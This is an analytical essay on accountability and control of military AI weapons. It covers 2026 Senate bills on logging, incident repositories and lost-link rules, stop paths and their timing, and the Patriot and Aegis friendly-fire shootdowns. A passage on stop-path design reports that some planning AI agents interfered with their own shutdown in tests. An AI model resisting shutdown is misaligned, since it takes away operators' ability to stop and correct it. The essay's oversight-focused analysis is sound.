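Several proposals in the US Congress would make keeping use records a legal duty. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would require the Pentagon to keep "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would have to let reviewers check after an engagement whether people had been able to exercise responsibility over the use of force. The duty would cover any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so it would apply to Maven.

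The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which a programme could use to excuse a munition that transmits nothing. The bill doesn't mention the software version or say how long the Pentagon must keep the records. "Decision logic" is also unclear for a learned model. It could mean a list of rules, which the model doesn't have, or the model itself, in which case a programme could comply by archiving a copy. That would at least make replay possible, so the second reading is more useful, and Congress could easily write it into the text.

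The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would instead make logging and record retention a condition of approval before deployment, and it explicitly covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations. It would also require programmes to document known limitations, failure modes and assumptions in advance. This combines both kinds of traceability, and the advance documentation could be valuable in a case like Minab. If a programme had written down the assumption that someone keeps the target database up to date, an investigator could ask who was checking that.

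Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require target-selection data and logic to be kept and would create an incident repository. Liang considered final passage uncertain. According to MeriTalk, the House committee's version would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon.

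### An incident repository and the problem of secrecy

Logs help explain individual events, and a repository of many events can also reveal patterns. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would require reports of unintended behaviour, failures in human-machine interaction, and malfunctions that affect the use of force. It also covers cases where a system selects a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack follows.

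These near misses could supply most of the evidence. Suppose the munition's model selects an ambulance 90 times in a year, and operators stop all but three of the attacks. Three strikes in different places may look like bad luck, but engineers who examined all 90 cases might find that most happened at dusk, and could then collect more images taken at that time. Operators who cancel an attack and carry on with the mission have little reason to fill in a form, so the software should save these cases automatically.

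The bill tells the Pentagon to model the repository on aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. The best-known U.S. system of this kind is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report voluntarily. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them promptly. Anyone can search the database.

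Kelly's proposal shares some of these features. It would let operators report concerns about reliability "without fear of reprisal", and the Pentagon would have to analyse incidents and share the lessons internally. But the Pentagon would run the repository for weapons it buys and uses, whereas NASA doesn't regulate or punish pilots. The public would have no right to see the reports, but the congressional defence committees would get classified briefings on trends, risks and corrective actions at least twice a year.

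Some of this secrecy is justified. An airline loses little when a rival reads about its mistakes, but an enemy who learned that the drone's model can't recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting would use that netting to hide its tanks. Secrecy needn't stop the Pentagon from learning, because the engineers who repair the model and the brigades that fly it can have security clearances.

Secret information often fails to reach everyone who could use it. A fault that one service finds may affect another service's drones, a contractor's next model, or an ally that bought the same weapon. The bill requires the Pentagon to share findings within the department but doesn't mention contractors or allies. The 2019 note about Minab also suggests that a warning can get lost within one government when two databases aren't connected.

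Secrecy does much more damage to public accountability. Voters and victims' families don't hear the briefings, so they can't judge whether the Pentagon fixes its mistakes. The committees would hear about trends but might not get details on any particular strike. The Pentagon could publish the number of incidents and their severity without describing the weaknesses behind them, and release more detail once engineers had fixed the fault. It should also publish the number of engagements, or at least a rough range, because twelve wrong attacks in 100 missions is a much higher error rate than twelve in 10,000.

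Public databases are a poor substitute when the official records are secret. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, has an entry on Minab that draws on two reports and lists Maven and Claude as allegedly implicated. The database automatically classified the cause as "lack of capability or robustness". That classification is misleading if the main cause was an old label in a government database, but outsiders can't check the cause without the Pentagon's records.

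## How a weapon can be disengaged or deactivated

Good records can explain why a drone attacked an ambulance, but preventing the attack requires a way to stop the drone in time. The White House memorandum of 2026 requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can follow how a system operates and what it causes, and can correct it when necessary. It separately defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Retraining the loitering munition's model on more pictures of ambulances would be steering it, but the army would still need controllability for when the retrained model misidentifies one.

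The definition has no time limit. A brigade that watches live video of its drone hitting an ambulance and corrects the model a week later still meets the definition, because it has monitored the outcome and taken corrective action. Whether a weapon is controllable in a useful sense therefore depends on how much of it the army can stop, and how quickly.

### Forms of stopping

The table runs from the narrowest form of stopping to the widest.

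| Form | What it stops | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a launch | One mission, before it starts | A check before take-off |
| Abort an engagement | One attack | A radio link or an onboard check, and time to turn away |
| Fall back to a semi-autonomous mode | The weapon's own selection of targets | A link, and an operator who can select targets |
| Recall a unit | The rest of one weapon's mission | A link or a timer, navigation, and enough fuel |
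| Disable or destroy a unit | One weapon, perhaps permanently | Physical access, a self-destruct charge, or another weapon |
| Ground every unit with the faulty version | A whole fleet | A list of the units that carry it, and a way to reach them all |

Refusing to launch is the most dependable way to stop a weapon, because the weapon is still within reach, but it does nothing about weapons already in the air. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may not be able to recall it. Suppose a crew launches one weapon every ten minutes and then discovers that the seeker mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. When the crew stops launching, at most one HARM would still be in flight,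 whereas about 15 Harpies could still be searching.

If a weapon's choice of targets becomes doubtful, a brigade can keep using it in a semi-autonomous mode. The drone still searches, but it sends an image of each possible target to an operator and waits for approval. Scharre expects this to need relatively little bandwidth. The mode works well when the image model is faulty, but it does not help with a jammed steering motor, and it helps little if the operator sees only the word "tank" and not the picture.

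A recalled drone must navigate back, often with a live warhead. If it was recalled because its navigation failed, the ground crew may not want it to return, since it could endanger them. Some munitions, including the Harpy, can't return, so the nearest equivalent to a recall is to steer them into empty ground.

A weapon is easiest to disable when people are next to it. Scharre points out that the operator-supervised weapons of 2016 were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, with wired controls and a crew who could physically shut the weapon down. Someone supervising a distant drone can only reach it through software. Destroying the weapon is the last resort, and this has happened at least once without being planned. In Iraq in 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down a friendly Tornado, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft, killing nobody.

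A weapon that does not respond to commands is a problem even if it never fires. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog, and credits disarmament researcher John Borrie with the point that such weapons could in effect mine an area by accident. Troops would have to stay away until the weapon ran out of fuel or someone destroyed it.

Grounding a fleet is necessary when every unit shares the faulty software. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Tests had not revealed the fault, and inspecting one aircraft for broken parts would not have protected the other seven.

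### The timing condition

A stop prevents a particular harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect < time to harm.

Detection time runs from when the weapon begins to do something unintended until a person or a monitor detects the problem. The time to take effect includes any time the weapon needs to turn away or make its warhead safe. The condition follows from Scharre's work on operational risk, which treats the delay between a failure and its correction as a key part of the danger. The numbers in the next examples are illustrative.

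Suppose a loitering munition turns toward an ambulance 20 seconds before impact. An alert operator takes 6 seconds to notice and 5 to decide, the abort command takes 1 second to arrive, and the munition needs 3 seconds to steer clear. The abort therefore takes 15 seconds and succeeds with 5 to spare. If the operator spends the first 8 seconds looking at another munition, the total rises to 23 seconds and the abort comes too late. Because transmission and steering together take 4 seconds, the operator has to send the command within 16 seconds of the turn. A display that counts down to that deadline would be more useful than one that counts down to impact.

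A real abort during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo had similar timing. On 17 April 1999, according to an account that Scharre quotes, an American F-15E launched a missile at a suspected radar in Serbia, and the weapons officer steered it by remote control. Twelve seconds before impact, the missile's infrared picture became clearer, and the crew saw the outline of what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the missile into an empty field several hundred metres away. The crew took about nine seconds to detect the problem and decide what to do, and three seconds were enough to divert the missile. This was close to a best case, because the link worked and the officer was already steering the missile.

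Stopping a weapon after it has engaged the wrong target can still prevent further mistakes. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were against friendly aircraft. Crews had input into both decisions to fire, so human control didn't prevent these errors, but Scharre argues that it kept them from multiplying. A fully autonomous Patriot with the same faults might have kept firing.

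With a fleet, the number of wrong attacks depends on how long the fault lasts. Suppose 50 drones share a fault that makes every attack wrong. Each drone attacks once every 5 minutes, and the army needs 12 minutes to notice the fault and recall them all. The expected number of wrong engagements is

50 × (12 / 5) = 120.

Each minute sooner that the army recalls the drones prevents ten attacks. But if five of the drones miss the recall, they could make another 60 attacks in the next hour.

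Ammunition limits the number of attacks a weapon can make, which is why Scharre includes it in a weapon's "damage potential", along with the type of warhead, the speed of engagements and the geographic reach. The 50 drones can make at most 100 attacks if each carries two missiles, or 50 if each is a single-use munition. In both cases they would use up their ammunition within 10 minutes, so a recall that takes 12 minutes would be too late to prevent any of the attacks.

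Detection may well be the slowest step, since the army may first learn of a shared fault from a report of one burnt-out ambulance. Even in a control room full of instruments, operators can take a long time to find a fault. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, they took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was open. A repair tag hid the indicator light for the closed valve, and the light for the open one had failed.

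An automatic limit can take effect before anyone has understood the fault. After American share prices collapsed within minutes in May 2010, regulators turned to measures such as "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices drop too fast. As Scharre points out, nobody can call a time-out in a war, so militaries have to build their own automatic limits. For example, each of the 50 drones could wait for an operator's confirmation after its first attack, which would cap the total at 50 attacks however slow the recall was. If the drones can communicate, the whole fleet could pause after ten attacks. But an enemy who learned the limit could use ten cheap decoys to make the fleet pause.

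### Lost-link rules

A stop command only works if it reaches the weapon, and an enemy will try to jam it. A remotely supervised weapon therefore needs a lost-link rule, which sets in advance what it does when it can no longer communicate with its operator. The rule may let the weapon continue unless told to stop, or require it to stop unless authorised to continue.

To compare them, suppose the link works 60% of the time, an operator with a working link catches every fault, and five missions in every 100 would otherwise end in a wrong attack. These numbers are also illustrative.

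| Result per 100 missions | Continue unless told to stop | Stop unless authorised to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks that nobody stops | 2 | 0 |
| Sound missions abandoned | 0 | 38 |

Under the stricter rule, the brigade gives up 19 sound missions for each wrong attack it prevents. A more reliable link reduces both wrong attacks and abandoned missions but doesn't change this ratio. If the link worked 90% of the time, the figures would be 0.5 wrong attacks under the looser rule and 9.5 abandoned sound missions under the stricter one. The ratio depends on how often missions would end in a wrong attack. In a town where one in five would, the brigade would give up only four sound missions for each wrong attack it prevented.

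The calculation also assumes that links fail at random, but an enemy may jam a drone's navigation and its radio at the same time. If the link is down in four of the five faulty missions, four wrong attacks go ahead under the permissive rule. The strict rule prevents all four but also stops 36 sound missions, or nine for each wrong attack prevented. Jamming therefore strengthens the case for the strict rule.

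Yet jamming is also the main reason an army might reject the strict rule. If drones break off whenever they lose contact, an enemy with a good jammer can stop every attack. Under the permissive rule, the drones can still attack the enemy's tanks after jamming cuts off the operator's control.

A loitering munition can sometimes avoid this choice by circling and trying again. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of making contact, three attempts raise the chance to about 94%. Retrying helps when a hill briefly blocks the signal, but not when a jammer blocks it continuously.

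Armies can also let a weapon do some things without a link and not others. Scharre distinguishes three versions for uncrewed vehicles:

| Name | Attack targets that a person has already approved | Use lethal force in self-defence | Attack new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, within limits | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the "fail-safe" version still lets the vehicle attack approved targets, so it is more permissive than a rule that stops everything. Scharre thinks limited self-defence might be justified but doubts that armies need vehicles that attack new targets on their own. Jam-resistant radios still work over short distances at low data rates, so a person in a nearby aircraft or vehicle could often approve each target.

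The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would make part of this law. If communications failed or degraded, a weapon on an uncrewed platform could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This would rule out the fail-deadly version and, read literally, lethal self-defence too, because an unexpected attacker is a target that nobody selected in advance. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, but the 2023 edition has no specific lost-link rule.

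The bill doesn't define "unmanned platform", so a manufacturer could argue that a loitering munition is a munition and not a platform. It also wouldn't protect an ambulance that the drone's model had mistaken for one of the approved tanks, because the drone would continue attacking the ambulance as an approved target.

### When a weapon can't keep within its limits

The 2023 Department of Defense directive covers some cases where a communications link is lost, because it requires a weapon to end the engagement or get more input from the operator if it cannot stay within the intended time, area and other constraints.

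In effect, the directive allows a weapon without a link to continue inside its limits but requires it to stop at their edge. For example, the brigade's order requires the drone to finish by 14:40 and stay inside a four-by-three-kilometre box. If the drone finds a tank from the formation at 14:38, three minutes' flight away, it can't reach the tank before the deadline, so it must ask the operator or give up. If the link is down, it must give up. But if it finds the same tank at 14:30, one minute's flight away, the directive allows it to attack without contact, provided the order doesn't require contact.

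This makes the order's content very important. The brigade also told the drone to check back if the formation scattered. Like the deadline, this instruction is an operational constraint, so the drone should break off if it sees the tanks scatter and has no link.

The rule is harder to apply when the weapon can't determine whether it is within its limits. Suppose jamming blocks satellite navigation and the drone has to estimate its position from its own movements, with an error that grows by 100 metres a minute. After six minutes, a drone that seems to be 600 metres inside its permitted area could be outside it. The directive doesn't address this case. A cautious design would shrink the permitted area as the possible error grows, and end the mission when none remains. Spoofing is worse because it gives the drone a false position, possibly with no sign that anything is wrong.

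Schiff's U.S. Senate bill would be stricter. A weapon that couldn't stay within its limits would have to terminate the engagement, and it could resume only after both an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem, including assessing deficiencies and recommending changes. That is reasonable for a drone over a town, but a warship's defences can't wait for such an evaluation while missiles are approaching.

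### Safe states, and air defence under attack

When a weapon stops a task, it needs a safe state, which is a condition it can enter without causing further harm, such as holding fire or returning to base. The loitering munition, for example, might climb and circle while the link is down, then fly to an empty field before its fuel runs out.

Switching everything off is often unsafe. When the reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically, the chain reaction stopped, but the core kept producing heat and still needed cooling water. When the F-22s' computers shut down at the date line, the air force nearly lost the aircraft. A drone with no working flight controls falls on whatever is below. The U.S. Senate bill would require procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions", whereas the directive refers only to "system functions". If "all" includes the flight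 controls, designers would have to prevent an operator from accidentally disabling them over a town.

In air defence, holding fire can get people killed. The US Navy's Phalanx gun is a warship's last defence against anti-ship missiles, so if a monitor reports a possible fault during an attack, the crew can't assume that switching the gun off is safer. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an analysis published by the US Air Force's Air University, uses the Phalanx to show how the need for fast reactions threatens to turn human supervisors into liabilities.

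The safe state depends on what the approaching object is likely to be. In a hypothetical case, a ship whose shots always hit detects an object that might be a missile, which would kill 20 sailors if it got through. In wartime, the object might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two. In peacetime, it might be an airliner with 150 people on board.

| Situation | Chance that the object is a missile | Expected deaths if the ship holds fire | Expected deaths if it fires |
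|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack in wartime | 90% | 18 | 0.2 |
| Peacetime, near an air route | 0.1% | 0.02 | about 150 |

With the same suspected fault, a gun should keep firing in some situations and hold fire in others. Software can't reliably determine from a radar track whether a war has started, so the commander should choose the fallback in advance and change it when the situation changes.

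A weapon system can also operate under limits between firing freely and holding fire. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortars, automatically marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. A person then confirms each target before the system fires. A ship's system with a suspected fault could similarly fire only at objects that are low, fast and heading straight for the ship. This would leave some gaps in the defence, but few friendly aircraft would fit the description. If the crew has to shut the system down, another ship or battery should take over the sector first.

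According to Scharre's 2016 count, militaries in at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a mode that fires without waiting for human approval. For these systems, requiring approval for each shot is a safe state only when an attack is slow or small enough for people to handle. Against a large salvo, it may have the same effect as holding fire.

### An independent and secure stop path

The stop path is everything between the decision to stop and the weapon's response, including the button, the radio, the receiver and the mechanism that turns the weapon away. It should not run through the learned model that may have caused the problem. In a bad design, the operator's abort goes to the drone's mission software, which combines it with the model's output and works out a new plan. If that software has frozen, or gives the target more weight than the command, the abort has no effect. In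 a better design, a separate receiver controls a simple circuit that prevents the warhead from detonating and sets the fins to a preset turn, and the mission software cannot override the circuit.

A stop path is much less likely to fail when it is needed if it is independent of the mission software. Suppose the mission software malfunctions in one mission in 100, and the stop path fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in one mission in 10,000. But suppose the two share a computer and a battery, and a tenth of the faults that affect the software also disable the stop path. Both then fail in about one mission in 900 (0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011), roughly 11 times as often.

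A simple stop path is also easier to test. Engineers can try every input to a circuit with a few states, or prove how it will behave, but they can't do either for an image model. The end-stops that Richard Young thought were missing at Lohatla are a similarly simple safeguard.

The stop mechanism should also be independent of the weapon's software because some AI agents that plan their own actions have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. An image recogniser makes no plans and has no way to do this, but a future munition that plans its own mission might if its software had access to the stop mechanism. Designers should therefore deny it that access.

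A weapon should also be able to stop without an operator's command. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that teams of humans and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons. An onboard timer or area limit still works when the operator is distracted or the enemy is jamming the link. The directive requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions, but it doesn't explicitly require a stop mechanism separate from the targeting software.

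A stop path that is easy to use is also attractive to an enemy, who could try to ground the whole fleet with one radio message. A drone will carry out any command that passes its checks, whereas a person who receives a strange order over the radio may suspect a trick, as Scharre notes. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, and it applies the same rule to vendors. The directive requires cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures that match the potential consequences of interference by unauthorised parties.

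The control station can sign each stop command with a secret key and include the drone's number and a counter that goes up with every command. The drone checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects any counter value it has already received. Without the counter, an enemy could record a genuine stop command and replay it later. The public key can verify commands but can't create them, so an enemy who captures a drone can't use its key to stop the others. If every drone held the same secret key instead, an enemy could use the key from one captured drone to stop the whole fleet.

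None of this prevents jamming, which can stop even a correctly signed command from arriving. Removing the radio altogether would prevent anyone from hacking it, but Scharre calls this a strange choice. Malicious software could still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and the army would have lost its means of regaining control. A receiver that accepts only stop commands is a reasonable compromise for some munitions. An enemy who got past its checks could stop the drone but couldn't redirect it at friendly troops, and because the receiver transmits nothing, it wouldn't reveal the drone's position.

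How long a security check should take depends on how much the command stops. An operator with 16 seconds to abort a dive can't look up a code, so the control station should sign that command automatically. A false abort would lose one attack at worst. A command to ground the whole fleet should have a slower check, because a forged one could leave a brigade without drones in the middle of a battle. In the example of the 50 drones, a one-minute check would allow ten more wrong attacks. An army could prevent most of those attacks by having the drones hold fire as soon as the command arrives, and resume if nobody confirms the command within a minute.

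## Whether operators can notice a fault and intervene in time

An abort button prevents harm only if the operator presses it in time. The US Army's Patriot air defence system had a stop control in 2003, but Patriot batteries still shot down two allied aircraft that year and killed three people. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, described "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Operators could also abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by an Army psychologist who had studied the system for more than 35 years.

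To use a stop control, the operator of the loitering munition needs five things:

- **Information:** the screen shows that the drone is diving at an ambulance.
- **Understanding:** the operator knows that the drone will attack unless somebody intervenes.
- **Time:** enough seconds remain to notice, decide and send the command.
- **Authority:** the operator may abort without asking a superior.
- **Willingness:** the operator is prepared to overrule a machine that is usually right.

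If each of these were independently present 90% of the time, all five would be present only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Testing the button would not show whether any of them was missing.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no reply, so it fired, instantly killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

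The British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the surrounding air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms.

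The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds for the same decision. The figures may cover different stages of the engagement. The British figure is probably more reliable for the decision as a whole, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

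After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before each launch. Batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

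The official summary is much vaguer. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. It didn't explain either finding. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile, a recommendation Hawley considered hindsight. But a spokeswoman for US Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. If Hawley's account is right, the director had the authority to stop the engagement but didn't understand, or had forgotten, what the order would do.

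Only the F/A-18 case fits the description of a weapon that fired automatically. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to launch. The British summary lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But it also shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so this was roughly one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, but it was 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. A crew could therefore watch the software handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and still have nearly a one-in-five chance of being wrong when it fired. The Board concluded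 that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying, and recommended more operator control.

Sources disagree about who was responsible for these conditions. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing blamed officers' loss of skill after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing* (2024) doesn't deny human error, but argues that procurement officials and contractors made software choices that were central to the accidents. The British findings support both views, since designers chose the broad missile criteria and the Army trained crews not to wait.

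### How the Navy runs Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system defends warships with much the same automatic functions as Patriot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, found that the two services used them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Crews can also automate individual steps, such as IFF queries within a certain area, whereas Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing. The Army later tested a larger command post for Patriot, similar in concept to the one on Aegis cruisers, because it no longer considered two people in a van sufficient.

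The Navy's approach gives people more chances to catch a software error, but those people can also make errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

A Navy investigation published in December 2025 gives exact times for a more recent case. On the night of 21 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for Houthi missiles and fired at them. One jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile narrowly missed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost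 five minutes after the first report. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order might not have saved the first jet, but it could have mattered for a third aircraft, which the ship had targeted but not fired on.

The sailors on watch aboard USS Gettysburg didn't know that the ship's IFF equipment had failed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. The captain personally decided to fire, but human approval didn't prevent the error because the people in the room shared the same misunderstanding of the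 situation.

### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a drone operator ignores the drone's dive toward an ambulance. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as did the crew that fired at the Tornado.

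Loss of vigilance is a separate problem, because even an operator who distrusts the machine can stop paying attention to it. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre after the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains that people who monitor a system notice abnormal situations more slowly than people who control it directly, and then take longer to regain control. An alarm can help, but it may make automation bias worse if operators start to treat silence as proof that nothing is wrong.

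The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. Task difficulty and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

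The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained crews. But the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators more likely to over-rely on the system than no course at all. The study measured experience with AI in general, while in a control station, experience with the particular weapon, including its failures, is probably what matters.

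Too little trust is also dangerous. Hawley warns that operators who interfere too much when many missiles arrive at once can make the system respond too slowly.

### One operator and many weapons

Supervision gets harder as one person watches more weapons. A typical Russian or Ukrainian strike currently needs three to six people for each first-person-view drone, according to CSIS. If one person supervised 20 drones instead, the number of people per drone would fall by a factor of 60 to 120. Companies already advertise this kind of arrangement. Anduril, quoted in Just Security, describes teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator".

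In the earlier timing example, an attentive operator could divert the munition with five seconds to spare after it turned toward an ambulance. Suppose the operator checks each drone for six seconds in rotation and stays with any drone that does something odd. The operator will stop the attack only if the check on the drone that turns toward the ambulance is already under way at the turn or begins within the next five seconds. With N drones, the turn must therefore fall within an 11-second window in each 6N-second rotation.

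| Drones | Attention per drone each minute | Gap between looks | Chance of stopping the attack | Time needed for approvals every two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 seconds | None | 100% | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 24 seconds | 37% | 55 seconds |
| 20 | 3 seconds | 114 seconds | 9% | 220 seconds |

In the last column, each drone instead requests approval for an attack every two minutes, and a proper check takes 11 seconds. Twenty drones would need 220 seconds of checking every 120 seconds. An operator who tried to keep up would have six seconds per request, just enough to notice a problem but not to decide what to do about it. Even without breaks, an operator could handle at most ten drones.

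These figures are optimistic because they leave out operator fatigue and the time lost switching between screens. An automatic monitor could direct the operator's attention to the right drone. If it instantly flagged 35.6% of wrong targets, like the image detector discussed earlier, an operator watching 20 drones would have just over a 40% chance of stopping the attack, up from 9%. That improvement would require a monitor with no false alarms, but the one in the earlier example raised about 140 alarms for each real one.

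### What should count as human control?

One view is that a person should supervise a weapon continuously and be able to veto each attack. The best argument is that a supervisor can use information that nobody had at launch. For example, the supervisor may see an ambulance drive into the area when the weapon's own checks miss it. Supervision can also limit the damage after a first mistake, as Scharre argued about the Patriot crews. However, supervision depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam and on attention that operators may not have.

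The Pentagon instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a person can exercise before launch. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, defends this position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2025 essay in War on the Rocks. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses a learned model to find its target where communications are jammed. Nobody can override it after launch, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has chosen to fire, just as with today's radar-guided missiles. Horowitz argues that the phrase human "in the loop" implies continuous oversight, which many conventional weapons have never had. A rule requiring such oversight would also prohibit ordinary artillery shells.

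The comparison with a shell is convincing for short flights against well-defined targets. Nobody can recall a shell, but it lands within a minute or two, close to where the gunner aimed, and it doesn't pick a new target if the first one moves. A munition that searches for two hours can encounter people and vehicles that its commander never considered. The commander's judgment before launch covers only what they could reasonably predict, so a longer or wider search needs either supervision or stricter limits. Horowitz accepts part of this, and expects an autonomous tank to need a large degree of human oversight because it could meet such varied situations.

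Campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Its main advantage is that it requires a person to influence the outcome, so pressing a button without information or time doesn't count. Air defence systems such as Patriot, for example, had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley found that officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the control station as meeting that requirement. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot cases alongside three airliners that air defences shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one army.

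The US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. But control can be meaningful without being continuous. A commander who knows the target, the area and the weapon's error rate arguably has meaningful control over a ten-minute attack, even if nobody can recall the munition. Under this reading, the phrase is close to the Pentagon's standard.

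Both phrases are vague. According to Just Security, the United States explained in 2016 that its wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the environment. That is a fair reason not to set one rule for all weapons, but officials could still set a test for each. They could require commanders to predict in realistic trials what the weapon will attack, and operators to stop a stated share of deliberately introduced faults.

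### Displays, drills and limits on numbers

A display should show what mode the weapon is in and what the next command will do. Lieutenant White might have survived if the tactical director's screen had warned that "ready" meant "fire". The display should also make failed equipment obvious. After the Tornado accident, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off.

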